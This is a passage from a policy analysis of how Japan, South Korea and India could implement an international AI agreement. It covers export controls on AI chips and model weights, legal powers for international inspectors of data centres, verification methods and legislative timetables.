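The three export control groups are informal arrangements, so India needed no ratification to join them. Members coordinate their control lists by consensus. India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, mainly because China objects to admitting a country that has not signed the NPT, but it follows the group's list.

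### How India controls exports

India's main export control statute is the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act 1992. In 2010 Parliament added a chapter on exports of specified goods, services and technology. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade, part of the commerce ministry, publishes the control list, known as SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies).

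India's export control list has nine categories, according to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Handbook on India’s Strategic Trade Control System* (2026). The directorate handles licensing for most of them, while the Department of Atomic Energy handles nuclear items and the defence ministry handles munitions. A group of officials from several ministries reviews new applications for most dual-use items. Its members have 30 days to comment, and the group normally meets once a month.

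The reviewers must consider India's foreign policy and its treaty obligations. This requirement gives officials a clearer basis for carrying out an AI agreement than the Japanese trade ministry had in 1969, when a Tokyo court found that the ministry could not refuse export licences merely to comply with COCOM.

Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if the directorate notifies them in writing, or they know or have reason to believe, that it might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, missiles or a military end use. Violators face a fine of up to five times the value of the goods and can lose the registration they need to trade. Courts can also imprison them under the 2005 statute or customs law.

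The government amends its export control list by notification, without a vote in Parliament. In April 2017 it expanded the list to match Wassenaar's controls, eight months before India joined. More recently it has updated the list annually. The 2024 update gave companies 30 days to prepare (Directorate General of Foreign Trade (2024)), and so did the notification of 23 September 2025, according to TaxGuru (2025).

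### Chips, model weights and duty 4

The September 2025 update to India's SCOMET export control list filled a category that India had reserved for emerging technologies. The category now covers advanced chips, quantum computers and chipmaking equipment (Majumder and Srivastava, *SCOMET Update*, 2025). India therefore already has much of what duty 4 requires for chips.

Entry 7A302 of the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *SCOMET List* (2025) requires an export licence for chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. Exporters calculate this figure in much the same way as under Japan's rule. An H100 easily exceeds the threshold. A separate entry covers computers that contain listed chips.

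India's rule is stricter than Japan's in one respect, because it applies regardless of how fast a chip exchanges data. Nvidia's H800 would therefore need a licence in India but not under Japan's chip rule.

The Indian entry also contains what looks like a drafting error. A technical note gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second as an example that meets the threshold, but the formula multiplies trillions of operations by bits, and the result, 300 × 16 = 4,800, is below the threshold. The older A100 performs 312 trillion such operations a second and scores 4,992, so it meets the threshold under the example but not under the formula. Officials would presumably follow the formula, but an exporter would want written confirmation.

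India has no large producer of advanced AI chips, so the rule mainly affects the re-export of imported ones. In October 2024, for example, journalists reported from trade records that an Indian drug company had shipped more than 1,000 servers with advanced AI chips to Russia. India may already have required export licences for these servers under its controls on powerful computers. The new entry makes clear that a server full of H100s is a controlled item, but the government still has to enforce the rule.

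The new category does not list model weights. Its software entries concern chipmaking equipment, chip layouts and quantum computers. The munitions category includes software "specially designed or modified" for military offensive cyber operations, which might cover a model trained for that purpose but would not cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

Adding model weights to the export control list should be easier in India than in Japan. The handbook defines technology as non-public information, including formulae and algorithms, usable for developing, producing or using "any goods or software". Weights fit this definition fairly well, and the government would not have to link them to a particular kind of goods. It could add an entry for models trained with at least 10^26 operations and bring it into force 30 days later. The foreign trade statute already provides the licensing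 power and penalties, so the government would satisfy the Supreme Court's rule that a treaty cannot restrict people's rights without legislation.

Until then, officials could use the rule on unlisted items to stop a developer from sending weights to a particular military buyer, but could not easily use it to stop a transfer to a civilian buyer with poor security. India also exempts information in the public domain, so its controls, like those of Japan and South Korea, do not cover published models. Fines based on value would also be difficult to set, because a court would have to decide what a set of weights was worth.

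Even with the right entries, governments could disagree about whether India was applying them properly. When Amnesty International published a report on Indian exports to Israel in July 2026, India's foreign ministry responded that the country's dual-use exports complied with national law and international obligations, according to Hindustan Times' *India’s dual-use exports comply with international obligations* (2026). Duty 4 could lead to similar disputes because it sets no grounds for refusing a licence.

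### The dispute over nuclear liability

After the 2008 exemption, American and French companies expected to sell reactors to India. A statute passed two years later helped prevent those sales.

Most countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident and largely protect its suppliers. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act 2010 also let an operator recover compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service caused the accident. Many members of Parliament had in mind the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people and came from a plant owned by an American company's Indian subsidiary. In June 2010, shortly before Parliament voted, a court sentenced former managers of the subsidiary to only two years in prison.

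The suppliers' risk was hard to price or insure. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* describes the operator's right to claim against suppliers as out of line with international practice. By late 2025, no American or French company had begun building a power reactor in India under the new arrangements. Russia continued to build at Kudankulam, a project that dates from a 1988 agreement.

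India joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage in 2016, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* notes. The convention's model rules allow claims against suppliers only if a written contract provides for them or if someone intended to cause the damage. India's 2010 act gave operators a wider right to claim against suppliers. The government argued that the act was still compatible with the convention because operators did not have to use that right, but suppliers were not convinced.

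Parliament replaced the act in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. The President gave assent on 20 December (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The new act also repeals the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and ends the state's monopoly on nuclear power generation. It lets operators claim against suppliers only in the two cases the convention allows (Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025*). It is unclear whether every part of the new act has taken effect. The export control handbook of January 2026 still listed the 1962 act among the relevant laws.

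India kept its promises on safeguards throughout this period, but for 15 years its own law reduced what both sides gained from the deal. The same could happen with AI. If an agreement promised India access to frontier models and Parliament then made their foreign developers liable for any harm the models caused, India might not breach the agreement, but developers could still decide not to offer their best models there.

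### Principle or advantage

One explanation of this record is that India rejects unequal regimes but keeps the commitments it makes. It has observed its moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998 and put the 14 reactors under safeguards on schedule. The main evidence against this explanation is the 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful, but Canada considered it a breach of trust and ended nuclear cooperation.

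A less flattering explanation is that India joins when membership brings it technology, while avoiding limits on its own programmes. The 2008 bargain fits this well, since India obtained uranium and reactors while keeping its weapons programme outside the inspections. It also accepted being treated as a special case rather than an equal member. But India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the same rules for every member, and destroyed its whole stockpile, which is hard to explain by a wish for technology alone.

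These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI agreement led by a few states:

| Terms of the agreement | If India acts mainly on principle | If India acts mainly for advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The same limits for every state, but no help with technology | India joins | India stays out or seeks exemptions |
| Lighter limits for the leading states, with chips and models for India | India refuses | India joins if its own programmes are exempt |

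The specimen agreement belongs in the first row because its five duties apply equally to all members. Indian officials might still see it as unequal in practice. States that already have advanced chips and models would decide whether to license exports to India. If the parties later banned training above a certain size, developers that had already passed it could keep their models, while Indian developers could not catch up. The ban's date would work much like the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967.

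### India's position at the 2026 summit

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's statements on AI contain both concerns. At the G20 summit in November 2025, he proposed a "global compact on AI" with human oversight, safety by design and bans on certain misuse. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* contrasts his proposal with the American government's opposition to international oversight. India therefore does not reject international AI rules in principle, although Modi did not say the compact should be legally binding.

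Opening the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Modi compared AI to nuclear power and said it "must not be a monopoly". He included national sovereignty among India's principles. He also criticised the view that AI is a strategic asset to develop in secret, and argued that open code would make it safer, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This preference for openness could make India reluctant to require export licences for model weights, even though it already controls chip exports.

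Later that day, Modi told other leaders that AI governance should centre on the priorities of developing countries. He also asked companies to make their safety rules visible and verifiable (PMINDIA, *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). This suggests some openness to outside checks on developers, but he did not propose inspections.

The summit's declaration, published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. On security, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". India wanted a text that the United States, China and Russia would all endorse, as they did, so it was not solely responsible for this caution. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as stronger on investment than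 on binding commitments.

On 20 February, the day after the summit opened, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect technology supply chains (Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026)). The two governments also signed a statement on an AI partnership, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). India was willing to join a group built around a leading AI power a day after its prime minister had warned against monopoly. It gave up little by joining, because Pax Silica does not require India to limit its own AI development.

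India's desire for technology seems the better guide to whether it would join an AI agreement, and its conduct since 1998 gives partners fairly good reason to expect it to comply. Its negotiators would probably ask for access to chips and models and an equal say in setting the compute threshold. They might also try to exclude military and government models, as India excluded eight reactors from safeguards. The specimen agreement does not allow that exclusion, so its supporters would have to decide whether to accept it in return for India's membership.

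## Admitting international inspectors

Duty 3 of the specimen agreement requires each state to ensure that data centres admit international inspectors. A statute that let only the state's own officials inspect data centres would not be enough, because only the people named in a statute can use its inspection power. A foreign inspector who entered with the officials against the owner's wishes could be trespassing.

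All three states already admit foreign inspectors to chemical plants and nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA inspects nuclear sites under its safeguards agreements.

### What domestic law must supply

An inspection statute needs five things:

- a power of entry that names the international inspectors and defines what they may examine
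- a duty on the occupier to let them in, answer questions and produce records
- an offence for refusing or obstructing them
- a legal status for the inspectors, usually with immunity from arrest and protection for their papers
- protection for trade secrets, since prosecutors could not ordinarily charge an immune inspector who leaked one

Some statutes cover more, such as Uganda's chemical weapons act, whose contents page in Laws.Africa's *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition Control Act 2016* (2016) also lists clauses on search warrants, reasonable force, self-incrimination and the expenses of an inspection.

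States will also want some control over who inspects them. Under the convention's verification rules, as translated by Japan's Foreign Ministry, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and need not give a reason. If one member suspects another of cheating and requests a "challenge inspection", the rules keep nationals of both states off the team. The specimen agreement has no such safeguards, and a Korean developer would probably object to an inspector who had recently worked for an American rival.

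### Japan: a separate clause for foreign inspectors

Article 30 of Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, English text from Japanese Law Translation) gives foreign inspectors their own power of entry. They may enter places where people handle toxic chemicals and other places the international organisation designates. They may inspect and photograph documents, question people and take small samples without paying. Article 31 lets them install seals and monitoring devices at a manufacturer's plant.

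A METI official must be present at international inspections under Japan's chemical weapons law, and in some cases a Foreign Ministry official must be too. If necessary, METI officials survey the site beforehand. The form for the escorts' identity card, e-Gov's *化学兵器の禁止及び特定物質の規制等に関する法律第30条第1項の規定による国際機関検査等立会い証明書* (2023), has the English words "Member of Japan Escort Team" on the front. The back lists the inspection power and the penalty for refusal.

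The inspectors need no warrant. If a manager turns them away, the manager and the company can each be fined up to 300,000 yen (about $1,900), but Article 30 does not allow anyone to enter by force. For an AI developer, the same fine would equal the cost of about 34 seconds of training on the 100,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples.

Article 33 gives Japanese officials a separate inspection power that covers only licensed manufacturers and a few other regulated businesses, whereas OPCW inspectors can ask to enter any place within the convention's scope. The inspection articles contain no immunity clause, but Japan can presumably take the inspectors' immunities directly from the convention, which defines them precisely enough for a court to apply.

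Article 68 of the Reactor Regulation Act follows the same pattern for nuclear sites. A person the IAEA designates may enter in the presence of a Japanese official, within the limits of Japan's international agreements, and refusal is an offence.

### South Korea: statute and treaty together

South Korea's chemical weapons statute dates from 1997 and has also covered biological weapons since 2006. The 1540 Committee, a United Nations body that monitors laws against the spread of such weapons, lists Articles 14 to 18 and 25 to 30 of the 1997 statute among its enforcement provisions. Companies that handle listed chemicals must report each year, keep records for five years and accept official inspections. Korean officials accompany visiting OPCW inspectors.

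The committee also cites the convention itself as a second basis, which has domestic force under Article 6 of the Constitution. A treaty with the National Assembly's consent has the same rank as a statute, and the convention describes foreign inspectors' rights in enough detail that a Korean court could probably treat them as a power of entry. The same argument would be much weaker for an AI inspector, because Duty 3 is a single clause. Even with a detailed treaty, a statute would still have to set the penalty for refusing an inspection.

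South Korea's Nuclear Safety Act ties its rules for nuclear sites to treaties by defining "internationally controlled materials" as those subject to security measures under nuclear treaties and other agreements, according to the English text in WTO's *Nuclear Safety Act* (2020). An AI statute could define controlled chips or data centres in the same way. Article 98 lets officials of the nuclear regulator enter sites and examine records without a warrant, and an operator who refuses them commits an offence. South Korea runs these national inspections independently of the IAEA's, according to APSN's *Facility Inspection*, a summary from a network of Asia-Pacific safeguards authorities. The country's safeguards agreement sets the extent of IAEA inspectors' access.

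### India: strong penalties and two exceptions

India is a dualist state, so it has to give international inspectors their rights by statute. For chemical weapons inspectors, it did so in Section 3 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (The Gazette of India, 2000), which gives the force of law to the convention provisions listed in the act's schedule. If the parties amend those provisions, the government can update the schedule by notification. An AI statute with a similar clause could keep inspectors' rights current without a new act each time.

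*Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, a chapter of India's act published by the country's National Authority for the convention (NACWC), sets out inspectors' rights in Section 19. Inspectors may interview staff, demand relevant records, take photographs to resolve questions about an object or building, and draw samples. They have the immunities described in the convention. An Indian enforcement officer must accompany them and be present at interviews. The National Authority's training manual for these escorts includes a checklist of inspection activities.

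The inspectors need no warrant, but they cannot use force. In contrast, if Indian officers have reason to believe that a building contains evidence of certain offences under the act, they may enter it without a warrant between sunrise and sunset and break open a door if someone resists. They may also enter at night if they record why waiting for a warrant would let someone hide evidence or escape.

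Anyone who obstructs an inspection faces between one year and life in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. This is much heavier than Japan's penalty, but courts can hear a case only if the government approves the prosecution. The National Authority can also order a chemical company to close or have its electricity cut off. Cutting off electricity would be a very effective sanction against a data centre, which cannot run without power.

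Two clauses limit what inspectors can do in India. Section 4 lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it would harm national security or economic interests. Section 19(7) forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad. The United States put similar clauses in its 1998 statute implementing the convention. If India copied section 4 into an AI statute, the government could turn inspectors away from a data centre under Indian law, but doing so would breach duty 3.

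The trade secret clause also gives only partial protection. Section 44 sets a penalty of up to life imprisonment for disclosing confidential information that Indian officials obtain. Information that an international inspector obtains is protected mostly by the OPCW's own confidentiality rules, because Indian courts cannot try the inspector unless the organisation waives immunity.

India has no comparably detailed record of admitting inspectors to private nuclear sites. State-owned companies run its power reactors under IAEA safeguards, so the government can have them admit inspectors without compelling a private owner. If private operators enter the field under the SHANTI Act, their licences or a statute would have to require them to admit IAEA inspectors. Private data centres would need a similar requirement.

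### How far the IAEA can go

| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safeguards cover | All nuclear material in peaceful use | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Facilities that India has listed |
| Additional protocol in force since | December 1999 | February 2004 | July 2014, in a limited form |
| Access to undeclared places under the protocol | Yes | Yes | No |

In Japan and South Korea, the additional protocol lets the IAEA visit places where the state has not declared any nuclear material. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours to see another building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. India's version mostly concerns information about nuclear exports and practical matters such as inspectors' visas.

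Before South Korea's additional protocol gave IAEA inspectors wider access, the government had restricted their access to a laser laboratory in Daejeon. In August 2004, six months after the protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that scientists there had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but inspectors limited to declared sites might never have learned of it.

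Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether India could choose which data centres are open to inspection. If it could, India might list commercial data centres and leave out government clusters. A developer could then train a model on an unlisted cluster that inspectors would have no right to visit.

### Constitutional limits on entry

Article 35 of Japan's Constitution protects people against searches and seizures without a judicial warrant. In the Kawasaki case of November 1972, the Supreme Court considered how it applies to administrative inspections. The courts had convicted a meat seller in Kawasaki for refusing to let tax officials examine his books. The Supreme Court said that an inspection is not exempt from Article 35 merely because it has no criminal purpose, but it upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the tax inspection was not a means of collecting evidence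 for prosecutions, that the public interest justified it, and that officials could only threaten a penalty and could not physically force their way in.

Article 30 of the chemical weapons statute fits this reasoning, and an AI statute written the same way probably would too. The Diet could also set a much larger penalty than 300,000 yen, since the meat seller faced up to a year in prison. But if the statute let inspectors break down a door or search for evidence of a crime, it would also need to give a judge a role.

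Article 12 of South Korea's Constitution requires a warrant for searches and seizures, and Article 16 requires one specifically for searches of a residence. Courts have not extended the requirement to every administrative inspection. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless customs inspection in which officers opened an international parcel, tested its contents and found methamphetamine. In 2017 it required a warrant where officers had seized drugs to build a criminal case. An AI inspection could likewise require a warrant if officials already suspected a crime when they arrived.

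South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations adds procedural limits. Officials may inspect a company only if legislation authorizes it or the company cooperates voluntarily. They must normally give seven days' written notice, but may give less if the company might destroy evidence. They must keep the inspection to the minimum necessary and report the result to the company within seven days of finalizing it.

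India's Constitution has no express clause on searches. In *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra* (1954), eight Supreme Court judges declined to read in a protection like the American Fourth Amendment. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges rejected that ruling's view of privacy. They held that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may restrict it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and by proportionate means. An agreement ratified without passing a statute would fail the first condition.

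It is less clear whether a company has a right to privacy, but a developer could also cite *District Registrar v. Canara Bank* (2004). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to the stamp law in Andhra Pradesh that let an official authorise "any person" to inspect documents held by banks and others, and to take them away. It did so partly because the amendment set no proper limits on whom the official could choose or when a search was justified. An AI statute should therefore specify how the government accepts foreign inspectors and what they may take.

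### One inspection in three data centres

Suppose each state has ratified the specimen agreement but passed no new law. The agreement's inspectors suspect that a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without notifying anyone. The developer rented the chips from a private data centre, which has records of power use and of which customer used which chips. The developer controls the training logs and model weights.

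The inspectors use the timetable METI sets out for inspecting lower-risk chemical plants. They give at least 120 hours' notice, reach the site within 12 hours of arriving in the country, and hear a briefing of up to three hours. The inspection lasts up to 24 hours, and they have another 24 hours to write a preliminary report. With the minimum notice, the whole process takes at most 183 hours, or just under eight days. Training would take about 58 days on the 100,000-chip cluster, so the inspectors could easily arrive before it ended.

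Japan's Foreign Ministry can pass the notice to the owner, but the inspection cannot go ahead if the owner refuses. Under the AI Promotion Act, officials can only ask for cooperation. METI can enter businesses under the export control law, but it cannot use that power to check a domestic training run or to bring in foreign inspectors as of right. According to one unconfirmed report, the planned revision of the AI law will include on-site inspections. Only Japanese officials would conduct them unless the Diet adds a clause like Article 30.

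If the Tokyo owner consents, the inspectors can see the building, the chips and the electricity records. But the owner cannot consent on the developer's behalf, so the inspectors would need the developer's permission to read the training logs, test the model or copy anything. The owner's contract probably forbids it to reveal the developer's files, and it may also have to protect the secrecy of customers' communications.

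The Seoul inspection would achieve slightly more if Korean officials led it. The science ministry could use its powers under the AI Basic Act to obtain some of the developer's logs, but only if it suspected a breach of the safety duties. Failing to notify the government of a run is not a breach, and a company that only rents out chips may not count as an operator. The Act does not let foreign inspectors take part. Even with a new power of entry, the agreement's 120 hours would be shorter than the seven days' notice that Korean companies normally receive, so the implementing statute would have to set its own notice period.

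The inspectors have no right to enter the data centre in Hyderabad either. Section 80 of the Information Technology Act lets Indian officers search only public places, and a private data centre is not one. An Indian agency could perhaps obtain the logs under section 69 on national security grounds, but the rules under that section restrict who it can share them with. Giving the logs to an international inspectorate would need clearer authority.

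No existing law in any of the three states lets an international inspector test a model. The closest precedent is chemical sampling, in which an inspector takes a few millilitres and leaves the rest of the product behind. But part of a model's weights would be useless for testing, and a full copy would give the inspector the entire asset. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

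A statute could avoid this risk by requiring the developer to run the inspectors' tests on site and forbidding the inspectors to copy the weights. India's ban on sending chemical samples abroad is a useful model. Inspectors could take away a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the weights) and use it later to check that the developer had not changed the model. They would still need to copy some logs for their report, so the statute should specify which logs they may copy and who may read them.

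Duty 3 requires data centres to "admit" inspectors, but it does not give inspectors the right to examine logs, test models or take limited copies. A state could therefore argue that it had complied once the inspectors were inside. The parties would need to add these rights before their parliaments write the statutes.

### Verification with fewer visits

Some checks do not require inspectors to enter a site. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, so electricity records and satellite images can help reveal a large data centre. However, they cannot show whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions.

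Trusted servers could also establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres. This would help enforce duty 4 by showing whether exported chips had reached the country named in the licence, but it would not measure a training run.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips record occasional snapshots of the weights they process. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a small random sample of chips matched it. If a developer had secretly used 10 percent of its chips for another run, a sample of 44 would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9^44) of including at least one of those chips.

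The method requires secure recording features that the H100 was not built with, so it would be of little use on hardware already in data centres. Someone must also check that the owner has declared all its chips and has not tampered with them. Similarly, the IAEA's remote cameras and electronic seals reduce the number of visits, but inspectors must still install and examine them.

Remote checks need a legal basis too. An inspector who connected to a company's computers without permission could break the laws against unauthorised access, and a company could switch off a monitoring device it had no duty to keep running. Article 31 of Japan's chemical weapons statute, which lets inspectors install devices and punishes people who remove them without good reason, would be a good starting point for all three states. Parliaments might accept monitoring devices more readily than frequent visits by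 foreign officials, but they would also have to give inspectors a power of entry in case a device stopped reporting.

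## How long each state takes: two past treaties and a worked timetable

Japan, South Korea and India have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. The convention required each state to impose licences, declarations and inspections on private companies, much as the specimen agreement would. The Paris Agreement required very little new law.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

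The dates of signature and ratification below come from OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018).

| | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 13 January 1993 | 14 January 1993 | 14 January 1993 |
| Ratification | 15 September 1995 | 28 April 1997 | 3 September 1996 |
| Implementing statute | 5 April 1995 | By 1997 | 26 August 2000 |
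| Statute in force | 5 May 1995; inspections from 29 April 1997 | 1997 | 1 July 2005, except two sections |
| Signature to ratification | 975 days | 1,565 days | 1,328 days |
| Signature to statute in force | 842 days (first provisions) | 4 to 5 years | 4,551 days |

Japan legislated about five months before it ratified, following its usual practice. India ratified seven months before South Korea but took about eight years longer to bring its statute into force. A developer comparing only the ratification dates would therefore misjudge when each state could enforce the convention against a company.

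South Korea ratified the convention one day before it entered into force, just in time to be a party from the start. States that ratified after that date had to wait 30 days to become parties. China and the United States had ratified three days before South Korea. The approaching entry into force probably affected South Korea's timing more than the National Assembly's procedure did.

### The sarin attack and Japan's statute

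On 20 March 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan enacted its chemical weapons statute 16 days later. The statute had 48 articles, including rules for foreign inspectors, so officials had probably drafted most of it before the attack.

The Cabinet could have waited up to three months after promulgation to bring the statute into force, but the first provisions took effect after one month. *Chemical Weapons*, from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains that the government did not wait for the convention because it wanted to prevent another attack. Two articles on notifications took effect on 19 March 1997, and the articles on international inspections took effect with the convention on 29 April, according to Japanese Law Translation.

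The attack also encouraged Japan to ratify the convention early, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Kubo (2013), an official at the economy ministry, dates the Diet's approval to the same year.

A second law is a better measure of how fast the Diet can respond to an attack. The Diet passed the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995) on 19 April 1995, 30 days after the sarin attack. The act banned making or possessing sarin, and it was much shorter than the chemical weapons statute because it did not have to set up a system of declarations and inspections.

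Without such a shock, Japan can be slow. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it and passed an implementing law only in 1982, even though the convention has no inspections. Officials should therefore draft the bill for an AI agreement before an emergency. The Diet could then pass a full statute in about the time it would otherwise need for a short ban.

### India's gap between ratification and enforcement

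India's Parliament passed the statute 1,453 days after ratification, and the government took another 1,770 days to bring it into force. Section 1(3) of NACWC's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) lets the government choose the starting date, so it could have ended the second delay without a vote. The official database India Code lists the notification of 13 June 2005, which set 1 July as the starting date for every section except 18 and 39. Section 18 deals with the registration of companies that handle listed chemicals.

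The convention had bound India since April 1997, so India was a party for more than eight years without an implementing statute in force. This order is the reverse of the government's current rule that legislation should come before ratification.

India could still carry out some of its duties. It set up a National Authority by executive resolution on 5 May 1997, six days after the convention took effect, according to the Authority. It could also declare its chemical weapons and admit inspectors, because the state owned the weapons and the sites. For private companies, officials had to rely on other laws or on cooperation. An AI agreement could follow the same pattern, with India quickly opening an office to receive incident reports but waiting years for the power to demand them.

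The government did not publicly explain why it finally acted in 2005, but outside pressure probably helped. In October 2003, members of the convention had adopted a plan that called on states to complete their implementing laws by November 2005. India's WMD Act, passed in response to a Security Council resolution, became law in June 2005. The parties to an AI agreement could follow the 2003 plan by setting a deadline for each state's statute to take effect, in addition to one for ratification.

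### The Paris Agreement

All three states signed the Paris Agreement on 22 April 2016. *Paris Agreement*, a record in the ECOLEX environmental law database, gives the date the treaty took effect for each state.

| | India | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic approval in 2016 | Cabinet, 28 September | National Assembly, 3 November | Diet, 8 November |
| Formal act of joining | 2 October | 3 November | 8 November |
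| Agreement in force for the state | 4 November | 3 December | 8 December |
| Signature to joining | 163 days | 195 days | 200 days |

India did not need a vote in Parliament, so it joined four days after its Cabinet approved the agreement. But it joined only 37 days before Japan, and most of Japan's time passed before the Diet received the agreement. The Japanese Cabinet sent it to the Diet on 11 October, 172 days after signature, and the Diet approved it 28 days later. The upper house voted first, in late October, according to International Business Times UK's *Japan ratifies Paris climate deal four days after pact becomes law*.

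The agreement took effect on 4 November, before Japan joined, and according to the same report, the delay could limit Japan's influence over the detailed rules. A state that joined an AI agreement late could similarly miss the first decisions on what counts as a serious incident or how to measure a training run.

The Paris Agreement was easy to join because each state sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. Governments could rely on policies they already had, such as the emissions trading scheme South Korea had started in 2015. Companies took on no new duties on the day their government joined.

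These two treaties suggest that India commits quickly but can be very slow to bind companies, while in Japan and South Korea the two steps happen closer together. But two treaties are weak evidence for a general rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention dates reflect the politics of the 1990s and, in India's case, several changes of government. Governments also hurried to join the Paris Agreement because they wanted it in force before the American election of November 2016.

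Neither treaty was a response to a technology changing as quickly as AI was in 2026. That speed of change could make legislators act faster, but it could also make them reluctant to put a compute threshold into law.

### Votes in each parliament

To pass a law quickly, a government needs a majority and a sitting parliament. The figures below are for the governing parties in December 2026. They come from the most recent general elections and, for Japan's upper house, the July 2025 election. By-elections and members switching parties have changed some of them slightly.

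| Chamber | Governing parties' seats | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, House of Representatives | 352 of 465 | 233, or 310 to override the upper house |
| Japan, House of Councillors | About 120 of 248 | 125 |
| South Korea, National Assembly | 175 of 300 | 151 |
| India, lower house | 293 of 543 | 272 |

Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party won 316 seats in the lower house election of February 2026, and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, won 36. The two parties are a few seats short of a majority in the upper house, but their two-thirds majority in the lower house lets them override the upper house under Article 59 of the constitution. Opposition parties can therefore delay but not stop an AI bill that the government is determined to pass.

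In South Korea, the Democratic Party controls both the presidency and the Assembly, so a veto is unlikely. The opposition can delay a vote with unlimited debate, but three-fifths of the members, or 180, can end it after 24 hours. The Democratic Party usually gets the extra votes it needs from smaller parties.

Modi's party has 240 seats in India's lower house and depends on allies for a majority. His alliance gained a majority in the upper house in August 2024, which makes a repeat of the 1995 deadlock over medicine patents less likely.

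### When each parliament sits

Japan's ordinary session opens in January and lasts 150 days, though the Diet can extend it. The 2024 session ran from 26 January to 23 June, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's record. If the 2027 session keeps the same dates, the lower house would need to pass an AI bill by 24 April to leave the 60 days it may need to override the upper house. The treaty itself needs only 30 days, so the lower house could approve it as late as 24 May. The Cabinet can also call an extraordinary session at other times.

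The regular session of South Korea's National Assembly starts in September and can last up to 100 days. The President or a quarter of the members can call an extraordinary session of up to 30 days, so a majority party can keep the Assembly sitting for most of the year.

India's Parliament normally meets from late January to early April, with a break in the middle, then in July and August, and in December. In most months the government therefore has a fast route, either a bill during a session or an ordinance between sessions.

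### Existing powers only

The timetables below start on the day a government decides to carry out an agreed text. They end when a developer could face a penalty for ignoring the rules, except where the government only makes requests. All durations are estimates.

| State | What ministers could do | Estimate | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tighten export licensing for chips | 2 to 4 months | 55 days from ordinance to effect for AI chips in 2025; 114 days from draft to effect for chip equipment in 2023 |
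| Japan | Ask developers to follow duties 1, 2 and 5 | About 1 month | The consultation of less than a week on the 2026 AI Basic Plan |
| South Korea | Add chips and weights to the export list | 2 to 4 months | About 11 weeks from announcement to effect for the Russia controls of 2024 |
| South Korea | Require some incident reports by ministerial notice | 1 to 2 months | The usual 20-day comment period for notices |
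| India | Add model weights to the control list | 1 to 3 months | 30 days from notification to effect in 2025 |
| India | Extend incident reporting on cybersecurity | 2 to 3 months | Two months from CERT-In's 2022 directions to effect |

India is slightly ahead in this case because it already controls chips and could probably add weights without changing a statute. None of the three governments could fully enforce duties 1, 3 or 5 in this way, however long it took. South Korea's notice could also be challenged, and the fine for ignoring it is small.

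### Ordinary legislation

| Step (estimates in months) | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and consult | 6 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 6 to 24 |
| Pass the bill | 3 to 5 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 6 |
| Write delegated rules and bring the act into force | 3 to 18 | 3 to 13 | 6 to 45 |
| Total | 12 to 32 | 7 to 34 | 13 to 75 |

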